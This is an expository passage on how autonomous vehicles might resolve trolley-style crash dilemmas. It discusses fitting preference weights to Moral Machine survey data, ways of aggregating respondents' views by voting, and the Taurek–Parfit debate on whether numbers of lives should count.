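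The model makes similar errors with age. When a car was heading for a man and could swerve into a boy, only 11% of respondents saved the man, but the model predicted 42%. People seem to notice what kind of choice they face, such as human against animal or old against young, and give much less weight to everything else.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore added six terms, one for each kind of comparison that the Moral Machine's designers had built in. This raised the accuracy to 77.1%, almost as high as the network's. With these terms, however, a boy no longer contributes the same amount wherever he appears, because the model gives his side a bonus when the people opposite are old.

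The follow-up used the neural network to find more cases of this kind, then tested three of them in new experiments with about 2,000 participants. In the first, participants chose between a human and a dog. They saved an ordinary man, an old man or a homeless man in 79% to 91% of cases, depending on the lane and the crossing signal, but a criminal in only 63% to 78%. To explain this, Agrawal and colleagues had to remove the bonus for being human when the only humans were criminals, because a low weight for criminals was not enough.

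The second experiment tested addition more directly. If the same person joins both sides, both totals rise by the same amount, so an additive model predicts that people's choices won't change. In the original data, 66% of respondents saved a girl over an old woman when the girl was crossing illegally in the car's path. With a woman added to each side, only 53% saved the girl's side. One explanation is that people excuse a child for ignoring a red light but don't excuse the adult with her. The new experiment confirmed three of the four differences the researchers had predicted.

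The third experiment used crossings without a signal, where nobody knows who is at fault. Participants treated men and large people in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally. They gave women and athletes more of the benefit of the doubt.

After four rounds of additions, the model matched the network at 76.8%, but its weights had become hard to interpret. A man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog has 0.333, but most of the difference in how respondents valued them is in a separate term of 1.034, which favours humans whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals. In another model of the same data, which lacks that term, a man has a weight of 0.692 and a dog has 0.152.

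This matters to an engineer who hopes to take the penalty for reward B from the fitted weights. In the first model, the basic penalty for swerving is 0.427, or about 1.3 times its weight for a man. In the second, the penalty is 0.274, or about 0.4 times its weight for a man. The two models predict people's choices almost equally well, at 76.8% and 75.8%. A fitted weight can change a lot when somebody adds another part to the model.

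Some researchers now attach weights to circumstances instead of people. For *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), 101 participants read short scenarios, such as a farmer shooting a stranger who walks towards his barn late at night, and chose whether to blame the act, support it or stay neutral. The system grouped scenarios that people judged alike, had a language model list what the scenarios in each group had in common, and learned a weight for each feature. Its predictions matched the majority's judgment about 60% of the time. Language models given only the scenario and a question matched it about 30% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among three answers. Circumstances clearly help predict people's judgments, but 60% accuracy is still far from reliable.

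### Whose weights

The models of Agrawal and colleagues use one set of weights for millions of people who disagree. Fitting a separate set for each respondent would represent them more accurately, but a Moral Machine session has only 13 screens, which is too few to estimate 20 weights reliably.

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found a way to work with so few answers. They broke the characters down into general features, such as "female" and "doctor", so an answer about a female doctor is also evidence of how the respondent weighs other women and other doctors. They also assumed that each person's weights vary around the average of a group, such as a country. The model's estimate for a new respondent starts at her group's average and is revised with each answer she gives. This method is Bayesian, meaning it uses the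 rules of probability to combine prior expectations with evidence.

The model also learns which weights are correlated. If people who put a high weight on babies usually put a high weight on pregnant women too, it can use a respondent's weight on pregnant women to estimate her weight on babies before she has seen a dilemma that includes a baby.

Kim and colleagues fitted the model to each respondent's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. It did better than models that gave everyone the same weights and a model that treated each respondent in isolation. Adding more respondents did not improve the isolated model, because it did not use one person's answers to predict another's. They also found that 1,727 American respondents took longer over dilemmas for which the model predicted a close to 50% chance of either choice. The differences between weights therefore seem to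 reflect how hard people find a choice as well as which option they choose.

With enough data, a shared average is unnecessary. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits separate weights to the Moral Machine answers from each of 137 countries, leaving out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios.

But some people may not add at all. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate model to each of 55 people who had each made many choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. The model could learn a different curve for each feature, instead of multiplying it by a fixed weight, and one feature could change the effect of another.

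One participant cared a lot about whether a patient had any dependents, but hardly about how many. The participant also considered how many years of life a transplant would add, but only for patients with no dependents. A model with fixed weights cannot represent either rule. For example, it would count four dependents four times as much as one.

Yet the more flexible model was barely more accurate. It predicted 78% of this participant's choices, while ordinary logistic regression predicted 76%. Averaged over everyone in the larger of the two groups, the figures were 90% and 89%. An additive model can evidently predict someone's choices well even if she reaches them in another way. This accuracy is good enough for forecasting ordinary cases, but it is a poor reason to trust the model in an unusual crash, where the two ways of deciding may lead to different choices.

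### What nine to one means

If 90% of respondents would save a boy over a man, that does not mean they value the boy nine times as much. A survey about kidney patients shows why.

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, wanted to break these ties according to public opinion. They described eight patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. They asked 289 people to choose between the two patients in every possible pair.

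They converted the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of matches. If patients i and j have scores pᵢ and pⱼ, the chance that someone chooses i is:

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Agrawal and colleagues used the same rule, with exp(v) in place of p. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank got a score of 1. The runner-up, who differed only in having had cancer, got 0.236. The old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer in remission got 0.0028.

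If these scores measured worth, the first patient would matter as much as 361 patients of the last kind. Hardly anyone would accept that, and no participant said it. Freedman and colleagues warn that even the gap between the top two scores shows only that few people would choose the second patient over the first, not that saving the first is more than four times as important.

As with the forced choices between men and women, a large majority can come from a slight preference. If everyone thought that a boy mattered 1% more than a man and answered carefully, 100% would save the boy, and his score would be infinitely higher than the man's. The boy's lead would be much smaller if opinion were divided and a few people felt strongly that the man should live.

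Carelessness also affects the scores. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car. An obstacle appeared in each of two lanes, and the driver had to hit one of them. The obstacles included objects, animals, people and small groups. When drivers had four seconds to decide, their choices gave a boy a weight of 2.76 and a man 2.12, so the model predicted that 65.5% would spare the boy if they had to choose between the two.

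When drivers had only one second, the range of the weights shrank by half. If the gap between the boy and the man had shrunk in proportion, the prediction would have been about 58%. The range presumably shrank because the drivers were making more mistakes, not because they valued boys less. When one lane was empty, they hit the only obstacle in 12.0% of fast trials, compared with 2.8% of slow ones.

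A model with one value per obstacle predicted 91.6% of the slower choices, a much higher figure than any from the Moral Machine, but many of these choices were easy, such as a person against an object. A simpler model with a single value for all individual humans predicted 91.2%, so separate values for a boy and a man added almost nothing. The realistic setting does not seem to explain the high figure either, since *How does the method change what we measure?* reports that people make largely the same choices in virtual reality as on paper.

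The additive model also doesn't determine where the scale starts. A 90% chance corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 between two weights, so the boy could have 3.2 and the man 1.0, or the boy 12.2 and the man 10.0. Both pairs fit the 90% equally well, but the boy's weight is 3.2 times the man's in the first pair and only 1.22 times in the second.

Comparing one boy with two men would help to decide between the two pairs of weights. On the first pair, the boy has a weight of 3.2 and the two men total 2.0, so we would expect about 77% of respondents to save him. On the second pair, the boy has 12.2 and the men total 20.0, so we would expect almost nobody to save him. The Moral Machine included groups of different sizes. The kidney survey did not, so Freedman and colleagues thought it inappropriate to use their scores to trade one patient against several. They used the scores only to choose among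 sets of swaps that saved the same number of people.

The exact scores mattered little for breaking ties. In simulations, the computer matched the highest-scoring kind of patient with a donor nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. The results were nearly the same when Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993.

A driverless car that summed the scores would be far more sensitive to them. Four patients with the second-highest score have a total score of 0.944, so the car would let all four die to save one patient with a score of 1. With the almost equal scores, it would always save the four. Both sets fit the survey equally well as rankings, but the survey has no information about which set is right for groups.

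### A price for small risks

Governments also put numbers on lives, but they base them on what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. The value of a statistical life is the amount worth spending to prevent one expected death. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $94 to reduce their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $9.4 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation recommended the $9.4 million figure in 2015, according to *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016).

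A road agency can use the figure to decide whether a crash barrier is worth its cost. The department also recommended valuing an hour of saved travel time at $13.30, so a road scheme that prevents one death is worth about as much as one that saves travellers 700,000 hours. An agency cannot make comparisons like this with fitted weights, because they only measure people's value relative to other people or animals.

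The name is misleading, since the figure is a price for reducing small risks to people nobody can identify in advance. Goodall points out that paying $9.4 million does not entitle anyone to kill somebody, and that most people would not consult the figure before rescuing trapped miners. He suggests that a car's software should make the value of a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely. The standard figure applies least well in a trolley case, where someone is certain to die.

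Unlike the fitted weights, it normally doesn't depend on who is at risk, so a child, a pensioner and a convicted burglar all count the same.

### Equal weights or years of life

The best argument for giving everyone the same weight is that people have the same claim not to be killed. Killing a man of 80 is as much murder as killing a man of 20, and the law does not treat a killing as less serious because the victim was homeless. But in the second of the two follow-up models, the fitted weight is 0.404 for a homeless person and 0.428 for a large man, compared with 0.692 for an ordinary man. An engineer who put those numbers in a car would be building in a prejudice, however accurately they describe the answers.

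She could remove the weights she finds offensive and keep the rest, but she would then be relying on her own judgment about which preferences are respectable. Equal weights avoid this. They also match what most people chose when Bigman and Gray offered them equal treatment, and they comply with the German ethics commission's ban on distinguishing between people by personal features.

The equal-weight models predicted people's choices worst. Accuracy here only means agreement with what respondents clicked, so this result is not a reason to reject equal weights in a car.

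Equal weights do not always lead to equal treatment. Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the car counts both lives equally and tries to minimise expected deaths, it will always hit the rider with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. Many people would find it unfair to make him a target for having been careful. Goodall takes this as a sign that a car should perhaps ignore some information, or that maximising safety is too simple a goal.

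Others would count years of life instead of lives. If death is bad because of what the victim loses, it seems odd to ignore how much they lose, and death at 20 usually takes away far more than death at 80. Suppose a car must hit either one person of 20, who can expect 60 more years, or two people of 65, who can expect 20 each. Counting years favours sparing the younger person by 60 to 40, whereas counting each life equally favours sparing the pair by two to one.

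This idea has some public support. Sütfeld and colleagues describe a large survey by Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, who asked people to choose between road-safety measures that would save different numbers of people of different ages. The number of years saved influenced the choices more than the number of lives. When Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people what a kidney policy should take into account, 80 of the answers mentioned age and only 10 said that age should not count. However, the instructions gave age as an example, which probably increased the number of answers that mentioned it.

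Counting expected years of life has consequences that few of its supporters want, because age is not the only thing that predicts how long someone will live. Women tend to outlive men, and rich people tend to outlive poor people, so a car that strictly counted expected years would spare a woman over a man of the same age and a banker over a cleaner. It would also give less weight to disabled people if their condition shortened their lives.

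They could reply that the car should consider age and nothing else. There is a fairly good reason to treat age differently from sex or income. Everyone who lives long enough is young and later old, so a rule that favours the young can treat people equally over their whole lives, whereas a rule that favours women never favours men. But people who are already 70 when the rule begins would be disadvantaged by it without ever having benefited from it.

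The case for counting years is stronger in a hospital than on the road. Doctors know their patients' ages and medical histories, and are deciding whom to help with a scarce organ. A car would have a fraction of a second to guess people's ages from a camera, and would use those guesses to decide whom to kill. Equal weights seem the better choice for a car, but that conclusion comes from moral argument and could not have come from fitting weights.

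### Views that weights cannot hold

Even a respondent who wants equal treatment may have no way to express this to the model. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that models of the Bradley–Terry type assume people can judge each case separately and reduce all their reasons to one score.

Suppose someone wants driverless cars, taken together, not to kill men disproportionately often. Whether she would spare the man in one crash depends on what cars do in all the others, which the screen doesn't show. She has to choose anyway, and the model will treat her choice as evidence of how much she values men. Flanigan and Si prove that learning from separate comparisons can lose some preferences of this kind undetectably. More comparisons would not reveal them, even to a researcher who suspected they were there. Giving men and women equal weights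 would not satisfy her either, since men might still be killed more often for other reasons, such as crossing the road in smaller groups.

They also worry about people who cannot decide. Someone may have very strong reasons on both sides when choosing between her mother and 1,000 strangers, but almost no reason either way when choosing whether a trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If she answers at random both times, an additive model gives the two options in each case nearly equal values, so the values don't show which choice was agonising and which was trivial.

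In simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Flanigan and Si also propose asking people directly for their priorities, such as saving the most lives or sharing harm fairly, and using those priorities to interpret their answers to individual cases.

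## Combining respondents by vote

People disagree about trolley cases, but a car can take only one action in each. An engineer who wants the car to follow public opinion needs an aggregation rule, which combines many numbers or preferences into one decision. Voting rules are the most familiar kind.

A vote combines respondents' opinions, not the interests of the people at risk. Suppose 1,000 respondents consider a crash with five people ahead and one at the side, and 800 want the car to swerve. The vote is 800 to 200, while the people at risk are split five to one. Most of the respondents will never be near such a crash, and each has already weighed the five deaths against the one in her own way. A perfectly fair vote among respondents who all look down on homeless people would produce a car that is unfair to homeless people, whereas a dictator could order every car to count all lives equally.

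### From 18 million answers to one decision

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that chooses between crashes in four steps. The first step was to collect comparisons, for which they used 18,254,285 Moral Machine answers from 1,303,778 respondents, about 14 each. They described each outcome by 23 numbers: how many of each of the 20 character types it involves, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

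The second step was to learn a model of each respondent. Each has her own list of weights, β, and the average utility she gives to an outcome x is the weighted sum of its 23 numbers, written β·x. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise to each utility. The chance that she prefers x to another outcome, z, is:

P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

Here Φ(d) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d. If x scores 1 point more than z, she chooses x about 84% of the time.

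In the third step, they merged the 1.3 million models into one by averaging their weights, because a car that is about to crash has no time to run them all. In the fourth step, which happens on the road, the merged model predicts how voters would rank the available options, and a voting rule picks the winner from those rankings.

None of the 23 numbers records whether the car has to swerve. The system therefore cannot represent a penalty for redirecting harm in the crash with five pedestrians ahead and one at the side, and the penalty in reward B is effectively zero whatever the respondents think. This omission may not have reduced accuracy much, because Moral Machine respondents had only a weak preference for staying on course. But philosophers invented many of the trolley cases to examine differences like the one between swerving and staying on course.

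### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues report several accuracy figures, some of them from simulated voters.

| What they compared | Voters | Same winner |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights and true weights, 30 answers each | Simulated | 84.3% |
| Learned weights and true weights, 100 answers each | Simulated | 92.4% |
| Merged model and all the separate models | Simulated | 93.9% |
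| Merged model and all the separate models, two options | Fitted to Moral Machine answers | 98.2% |
| Merged model and all the separate models, ten options | Fitted to Moral Machine answers | 95.1% |

The first two rows, which test the learning step, are less encouraging than they look. The simulated outcomes had only 10 features. With 20 features, 30 answers per voter gave 74.6%. The real outcomes have 23 features and respondents gave about 14 answers each, so many of the individual models are probably poor. The researchers acknowledge this and think the method of Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues would help.

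The last two rows test only the merging. Across 3,000 dilemmas, the researchers checked whether the merged model picked the same winner as a Borda vote among the separate models. In a Borda vote, an option gets a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. They could not check the result against the respondents themselves, because nobody knows how 1.3 million people would have voted on those dilemmas. The 98.2% therefore measures agreement with the Borda vote, not how often the system does what respondents want, let alone how often it does the right thing.

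### Why the voting rules agree

Theorem 4.1, in the full version of the paper, shows that the designers of this system do not need to argue for one voting rule over the others, even though different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. The theorem applies to every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option lose because some voters moved it up. Borda and plurality (which counts first places) both qualify. Under the model, every such rule picks the option with the highest average utility, at least as a joint winner.

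The theorem also covers the choice rule that Agrawal and colleagues used, which makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose a car can go left, right or straight on, and exp(v) is 3 for left, 2 for right and 1 for straight on. The chance that a voter ranks left first is then 3/6. If she does, the chance that she ranks right second is 2/3, so the ranking "left, right, straight" has a probability of 1/3, and we would expect it in 20 out of 60 votes. The table lists all six rankings, pairing each with the one that swaps left and right.

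| Left above right | Votes | Left and right swapped | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, straight | 20 | Right, left, straight | 15 |
| Left, straight, right | 10 | Right, straight, left | 5 |
| Straight, left, right | 6 | Straight, right, left | 4 |

Left has the most first places, with 30 against 20 for right and 10 for straight on. It wins the Borda vote with 81 points, against 64 for right and 35 for straight on. When voters compare two options at a time, left beats right by 36 to 24 and straight on by 45 to 15. Left beats right each time because every ranking in the table that puts left above right is more common than the same ranking with the two swapped. A rule would have to be biased towards right, or respond perversely to votes, to choose right and reject left.

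The car can therefore score each option using an additive model with the averaged weights and choose the one with the highest total, without holding a vote.

Under the model, removing a losing option also leaves the Borda winner unchanged, which ordinary votes don't guarantee. If one voter ranks five options x, u, v, y, w and another ranks them y, w, x, u, v, then x beats y by 6 points to 5. Without u and v, y beats x by 3 points to 2, although neither u nor v was winning. The "doomsday" action caused the same problem for Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting.

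### What averaging hides

These results assume that each respondent's utility is a weighted sum, that the noise is independent and equally large for every option, and that one merged model of the same kind can stand in for all the respondents. The third assumption leaves out the most, because real respondents may disagree, and averaging them into one model removes that disagreement before the vote. All 60 votes above came from a single model, so those voters differ only by chance.

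Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, studied two classes of voting rule. One relies on which option a majority prefers in each pair, and the other on how high each option comes in people's rankings. They proved that well-known rules from both classes agree when the votes come from a single utility model of the usual kinds. They also give an example where the classes disagree, which fits the three directions:

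| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| Left, right, straight | 4 |
| Right, left, straight | 2 |
| Right, straight, left | 3 |
| Straight, left, right | 2 |

Left beats each of the other options by 6 votes to 5, but right has the most first-place votes and wins the Borda count by 14 points to 12. Fioravanti and colleagues suggest that when different rules choose the same option, their agreement helps to justify the choice. The agreement seems to offer less support than they suggest when the rules agree only because one averaged model produced all the votes.

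Averaging can overturn a clear majority. Suppose 70% of respondents score swerving 1 point above staying, and 30% score staying 3 points above swerving. According to their models, the first group would vote to swerve 84% of the time and the second group almost never, so swerving would get about 59% of the votes. But the average score difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the car stays. The minority may not feel more strongly than the majority, because consistent answers also produce large weights. It could overrule the majority just by answering more carefully.

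Noothigattu and colleagues propose replacing the single merged model with a mixture of several, which could represent opposing groups of respondents. They point out that their theory would then no longer apply, so somebody would have to choose a voting rule after all.

### Minorities and strategic answers

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does to a minority. They assumed two groups, each of which agrees internally, and treated each group's weights as an arrow whose direction shows its priorities. All the arrows have the same length, which rules out the effect of larger weights. If dilemmas vary equally in every direction, the groups disagree more often the wider the angle between their arrows. The minority's share of the disputes is:

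(angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's) ÷ (angle between the two groups' arrows)

Suppose 70% of respondents care only about how many people survive, and 30% care only about sparing people who obey the law. The two groups' arrows are at right angles. The averaged arrow has weights of 0.7 for survivors and 0.3 for obeying the law, which puts it about 23° from the majority's. The minority therefore wins 23/90, or about 26%, of the disputes, a little less than its share of the population. If the groups' arrows were 150° apart, it would win only about 13%. If the groups wanted exactly opposite things, it would win none, because the averaged arrow would point in the same direction as the majority's.

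These figures would differ on real roads, where some dilemmas are far more common than others. But a car with one fixed set of weights could still favor the same group in crash after crash.

Things get worse for the minority if people misreport their views. In the example, the majority could pretend to prefer sparing people who break the law by reporting weights of 0.90 for survivors and −0.43 for obeying the law. Averaged with the minority's honest answers, these give 0.63 for survivors and almost exactly 0 for obeying the law, so the majority gets precisely the car it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can do this whatever the minority reports. If the two groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, at least one of them can always gain by changing its answers.

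Probably few Moral Machine visitors answered strategically, because no car's behaviour depended on their answers. But if a regulator announced that the next survey would set the weights in every new car, manufacturers and motorists' associations would have an obvious reason to organise strategic voting.

### Other ways to combine the answers

One alternative is to take the median of the respondents' figures for each weight. This removes the incentive to lie in the two-group case, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another alternative is to pick one respondent at random and use all of that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of getting its way. Feffer and colleagues note the standard complaint that this leaves too much to chance, which is hard to dismiss when the decision is about who dies.

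In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that respondents also have no reason to lie if their models vote separately on each dilemma. Such a vote counts only which option each person prefers, so exaggeration is pointless. They also show how to choose weights that satisfy respondents as much as possible overall while limiting how badly any person or group does. They applied these methods to people's preferences about trolley problems and kidney patients, among others. In a trolley case, however, the limit applies to how badly the car's choices fit a respondent's preferences, so it could spare her a policy she detests but would not protect a pedestrian.

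A third approach is meant to give every group its fair share over many decisions. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, fitted a model to the Moral Machine answers from each of 197 countries and had the models vote in 100 rounds on options chosen because the countries disagreed about them. A single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country made the same choice as a simple count of votes in 84% of rounds. Proportional rules, which give more influence to groups that have often lost, satisfied the countries much more equally. No rule of this kind can remove every incentive to lie about preferences.

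Proportional rules make good sense for a university department that hires someone every year, because the same people vote each time and live with all the results. Crashes usually harm different people each time. Suppose a car hits a man at the side of the road because the minority that favours swerving was owed a decision. He gained nothing from the earlier crashes in which the majority got its way, and if he had stood there a week earlier, the car might have stayed on course. Chandak and colleagues say that their results do not show such models are fit for real use.

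In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) avoid taking turns by averaging angles instead of weights. With two groups, the combined arrow starts at the majority's arrow and turns towards the minority's by a fraction of the angle equal to the minority's share of respondents. In the example, it turns 30% of 90°, or 27°, so the minority wins exactly 30% of the disputes, and identical crashes still get identical treatment. However, this method is easy to exploit. If the minority pretends to want fewer survivors by reporting an arrow 120° from the majority's, the combined arrow turns 36° and the minority wins 40% of the disputes.

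| Method | Disputes won by a 30% minority, if all are honest | Can lying pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Average the weights | Under 30%, sometimes none | Yes |
| Median of each weight | None | No |
| One respondent at random | 30% on average | No |
| Separate vote on each dilemma | None | No |
| Proportional voting over time | About 30% | Yes |
| Average the angles | 30% | Yes |

The choice of method may often matter little in practice. Baharav and colleagues found that voters in the original Moral Machine data had fairly similar weights, and that every method they tried gave each group at least its share. The methods produced different results only when the researchers selected voters who disagreed more.

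People could also vote on policies instead of individual crashes. One experiment in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* treats countries as voters and 100 complete sets of weights as the candidate policies. A government could publish such a policy for public debate before anyone was hurt, which it could not do with a vote held inside the car.

### A last resort

Noothigattu and colleagues would use the vote only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do. They hope engineers will add ethical and legal principles over time. These principles would not need to cover every case, because the car could fall back on the vote in the rest.

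This defence is reasonable up to a point. A car with failed brakes will do something, and if the law doesn't specify what, somebody at the manufacturer will probably decide. Asking the public is arguably better. The condition also deals with some of the worst preferences, since a law like the one Germany's ethics commission recommended would bar the car from using age or gender. Engineers would then have to refit the model without those features rather than simply delete their weights.

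The defence includes no reason to give the vote authority over the remaining cases. If no law covers a crash, legislators may not have thought about it yet, and that gap is no reason to defer to a website's visitors.

### What a vote settles

If there is a moral truth about trolley cases, a vote might be good evidence of it. Noothigattu and colleagues cite a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and others that combining many people's views could give a morally better system than any one person's, because individual mistakes would cancel out. The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each person's chance is 40%, that falls to about 2%. Adding voters therefore helps only if people are usually right about that kind of case, and nobody can check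 this without already knowing the answers.

Moral mistakes are often not independent. Averaging cancels only the mistakes that differ from person to person, so if most respondents share a prejudice in favour of executives, averaging a million answers will measure that prejudice very precisely without removing it.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object that facts about people's preferences do not by themselves imply what anyone ought to do. They think the premise that would fill this gap, that machines ought to follow people's preferences, is plainly false because people often behave badly. They also warn that "utility" has two meanings. Classical utilitarians use it for something valuable in itself, such as happiness, while in a voting model it measures only what somebody prefers, possibly out of prejudice. The option with the highest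 average utility may therefore not be the one a utilitarian would choose. They add that the system's designers describe its decisions as "credible", which does not mean the decisions are ethical.

If there is no moral truth, the vote cannot be wrong about it, but the result still depends on how the vote is set up. A relativist could say that the car should follow the standards of its society, and use a vote to find out what they are. But the 11 voters above all know what they want, and the group still prefers left under one reasonable rule and right under another. Somebody also has to decide who may vote and what they may vote on. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker note that leaving race out of the Moral Machine was an ethical choice, and the designers made it before anyone had answered a question.

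A vote can still matter as a fair procedure, whether or not there is a moral truth. People who lose a fair election generally have some reason to accept the result. The case is much weaker for a vote among models, because the respondents never voted on what cars should do. They answered about 14 questions each, and a program predicted the rest. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney patients, argues that combined preferences cannot represent people if the models of the individuals are inaccurate. It recommends citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss and try to agree on a policy. An assembly could hear from pedestrians and the families of crash victims, and its members could change their minds, which a fitted model cannot do. If they still disagreed, they would need a voting rule, but they could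 discuss which one to use.

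## Adding up the people at risk

Whoever chooses a machine's rule for trolley cases, whether engineers or voters, has to decide how to combine the losses of the people at risk. Reward A makes five deaths five times as bad as one, on the assumption that losses to different people add up. Some philosophers deny that they do, and people who agree that all lives count equally can still disagree about whether to add up the losses.

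### Two plans for a scarce drug

Suppose a hospital uses software to divide a scarce drug among six patients. Under the unequal plan, one patient has a 0.9 risk of death and the other five have a 0.1 risk each. Under the equal plan, each of the six has a 0.3 risk.

Software that adds up the risks chooses the unequal plan, which has 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4 expected deaths, over the equal plan, which has 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. Software that protects whoever is worst off compares only the highest risk in each plan, so it chooses the equal plan, where that risk is 0.3 rather than 0.9.

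Both rules ignore something that seems to matter. The sum leaves out who bears the risk, so a plan that left one patient certain to die and the others with a risk of 0.08 each would also score 1.4. The worst-off rule counts only the risk to the person in most danger. If the hospital had 5,000 other patients instead of five, about 1,000 more people would die under the equal plan than under the unequal one, and the rule would still favor it. The hospital could use its records to check whether the risks are accurate, but not to decide which rule to use.

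### Taurek's coin

The best-known attack on adding people up is Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), which uses Foot's case of the scarce drug that can save either one patient or five others. Most people would give it to the five. If Taurek knew none of the patients, he would toss a coin, because that gives all six the same chance. He would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

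Taurek begins with a case in which a drug can save either his friend David or five other people. He thinks he could give David the drug without acting wrongly, and he expects many readers to agree. But if the five deaths were so much worse that any impartial person had a duty to prevent them, liking David would hardly release him from that duty. Similarly, an army doctor who owes the drug to five soldiers may not give it to a friend instead just because he would rather save the friend.

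Taurek next supposes that the drug belongs to David. Someone might urge David to give it up because five deaths are worse than one, but David could reasonably ask, "Worse for whom?", since his own death is worse for him. Taurek thinks that David may keep his drug, and that anyone else who owned it could take David's side and give it to him.

Both arguments rest on a view about what makes a death bad. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five rather than one, because the five are worth five times as much to him. With people, he considers what each one would lose, and nobody loses more because four others die too. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not give anybody a migraine. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, distinguishes losses *to* persons, which Taurek considers, from losses *of* persons, which he refuses to consider because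 that would treat people like objects. Sanders thinks that numbers are always relevant and may sometimes be decisive.

Taurek makes an exception that matters for machines. A volcano is erupting on an island, and a Coast Guard captain can sail first to the many people at the north end or to the few at the south end. Taurek allows that the captain may have a duty to go north. The ship belongs to all the islanders, and before any of them knew where they would be, they could have agreed to save the larger group because that policy gave each of them the best chance of rescue. This justification fails if some islanders know they will always live in the south, since they would pay the same for the ship and get less protection.

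A regulator who writes a rule for driverless cars is in much the same position as the islanders, because she writes it before anyone knows who will be in which crash. So even someone who accepts Taurek's argument could favour a rule that counts lives. But a woman who always cycles alone could complain, like the southerners, that she will be the one person at risk far more often than one of the five.

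### Parfit's reply

Derek Parfit (1978) answers Taurek's arguments one at a time in *Innumerate Ethics*. He accepts that David may keep his own drug, but thinks this permission is agent-relative, meaning David has it because the life at stake is his. A stranger who loses nothing either way does not have it.

If permissions did transfer in the way Taurek needs, the results would be hard to accept. Many people think that you need not give up your own arm to save a stranger's life. By Taurek's principle, an onlooker would then be permitted to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, even if he would lose nothing by saving either. Taurek accepts this, but Parfit could think of nobody else who would.

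His answer about friendship is similar. Losing someone you love is terrible, and the prospect of that loss can release you from an obligation that would bind a person with nothing to lose. Contracts and military duties may bind people even then, which is why the army doctor has no such excuse.

Parfit then turns to the idea that suffering does not add up. Fifty headaches spread over one person's life involve more suffering than a single headache, although she never feels all fifty at once. Since suffering can be added up across different moments, he sees no reason why it can't also be added up across different people.

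This shows that the sum makes sense, but not that the larger sum should decide what to do. Someone could agree that more people would suffer and still want to give each of them an equal chance of escape. Parfit grants that there is a case for flipping a coin, but thinks it is outweighed when the choice is between one stranger's life and another's arm, or between one life and five. David is unlucky to be alone, but a coin could only pass bad luck on to somebody else. Parfit also denies that saving the larger group shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

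One can reject Taurek's conclusion and still think a coin toss is sometimes appropriate. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends the view that numbers count, but that when one group has 1,000,000 people and the other has 1,000,001, the value of tossing a coin might outweigh the value of saving one extra person.

*Don't Count on Taurek* contains a different objection, that his view leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose a rescuer considers saving David exactly as good as saving the five, and exactly as good as saving the five plus a sixth person. Then saving five must be exactly as good as saving six, but it would be monstrous to leave the sixth person behind when rescuing her requires no sacrifice. A follower of Taurek could reply that Taurek never called the outcomes equally good and only refused to rank David against a group, which leaves him free to rank six above five.

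### The person who breaks the tie

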